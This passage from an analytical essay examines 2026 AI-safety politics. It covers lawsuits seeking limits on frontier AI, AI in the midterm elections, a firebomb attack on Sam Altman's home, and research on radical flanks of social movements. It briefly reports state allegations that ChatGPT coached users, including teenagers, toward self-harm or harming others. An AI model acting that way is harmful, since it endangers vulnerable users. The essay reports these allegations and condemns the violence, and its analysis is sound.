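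According to Swenson, the plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The claim probably serves a legal purpose, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost something. It also resembles the distraction argument, except that the plaintiffs blame the companies, not other advocates, for the diversion.

By November 13, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response. The case looks hard to win. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety failures persuasive but objects that a company may be able to control a system it does not fully understand. He adds that proving AI is dangerous does not prove that a judge has the authority to suspend a whole field of development. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported similar doubts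 among lawyers about suing before a disaster has happened.

Some state governments have linked the two concerns more closely. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. Florida, which had sued in June over harm to children, asked a judge in September to bar new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In these cases, officials used lawsuits over present harms to seek limits on future systems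 as well. This is roughly what Sherman means by a side road, though the attorneys general did not need a movement to do it.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The midterm campaign was the first large test of McCoy's argument about power. In September, Common Dreams' *Free Advice Offered for Democrats in Need of a Position on AI* (2026) quoted a complaint that candidates were avoiding AI, a popular issue, because they feared attack ads from super PACs funded by AI billionaires and companies.

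Groups that wanted AI rules also tried to make it risky for politicians to stay silent. On October 7, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, the Guardrails Alliance super PAC announced a push against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

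Some of the money supporting regulation came from the AI industry itself. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was more than half of what Leading the Future had reported raising by spring. A voter who saw an advertisement for AI rules would have struggled to tell whether a union or an AI company had paid for it.

Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had co-sponsored the June preemption draft, claimed the result as a mandate for AI guardrails. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Politicians often read support for their own policies into a victory, and people who voted for Democrats may have had other reasons.

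Analysts were more careful. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI had become a prominent issue and that candidates of both parties campaigned on it, talking about jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. The pro-safety groups' success may partly reflect the size of the Democratic victory, since a group that backed many Democrats would have done well regardless of its advertisements.

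Even a clear victory would not show that the two groups had formed a lasting coalition. A union and a catastrophic-risk donor can help elect the same candidate without meeting or saying which harms the new law should cover. The Guardrails demands called for commitments from candidates but did not bind the groups to each other. A coalition can also survive defeat, as when the sponsors of SB 1047 returned with SB 53 after the veto. A better test will come in 2027 if a committee offers one group most of what it wants and its election allies have to decide whether to object.

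### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He reportedly had a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and had written online about existential risk. He had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server.

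PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". According to Transformer, others who work on AI risk also quickly condemned it, but many social media users outside the field cheered. Some advocates of a broad movement conclude that people angry about AI need a peaceful outlet. Transformer points to climate campaigners, who have described existential stakes for decades without the violence against oil executives that one might expect. Leicht's side could answer that a larger movement would attract more unstable people and give them more frightening messages, but one attack is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

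Sociologists call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank, and have studied whether it helps or hurts moderates. Haines found in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that donations to moderate civil rights organizations rose as Black activism became more radical in the 1960s. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates, but civil rights was also becoming more prominent for other reasons. In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), people supported a moderate group more after reading about another group's radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

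Violence has a worse record. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined mass nonviolent campaigns, most of them against governments, and found that they often succeeded despite an armed group on the same side but seldom because of it. Armed groups tended to accompany lower participation, which made success less likely. The finding applies only loosely to AI, because a lone attacker is very different from an armed uprising. It matters most to advocates of a broad movement, whose plan depends on parents and teachers feeling safe enough to turn up.

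Leicht takes this research to show that radicals help moderates only when the public can easily tell them apart. He doubts the public could do that in AI safety, where the same donors might pay for both protests and policy research. Organizations have tried to keep their distance from radicals. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI development down.

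The attack did not stop present-harm groups from working with catastrophic-risk groups. Consumer and child-safety organizations signed the September letter five months later, and Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative joined the lawsuit in November. PauseAI took part in neither. Other groups may have been wary of it after April, or PauseAI may have found the letter too weak, since the signers asked for safety standards rather than a halt.
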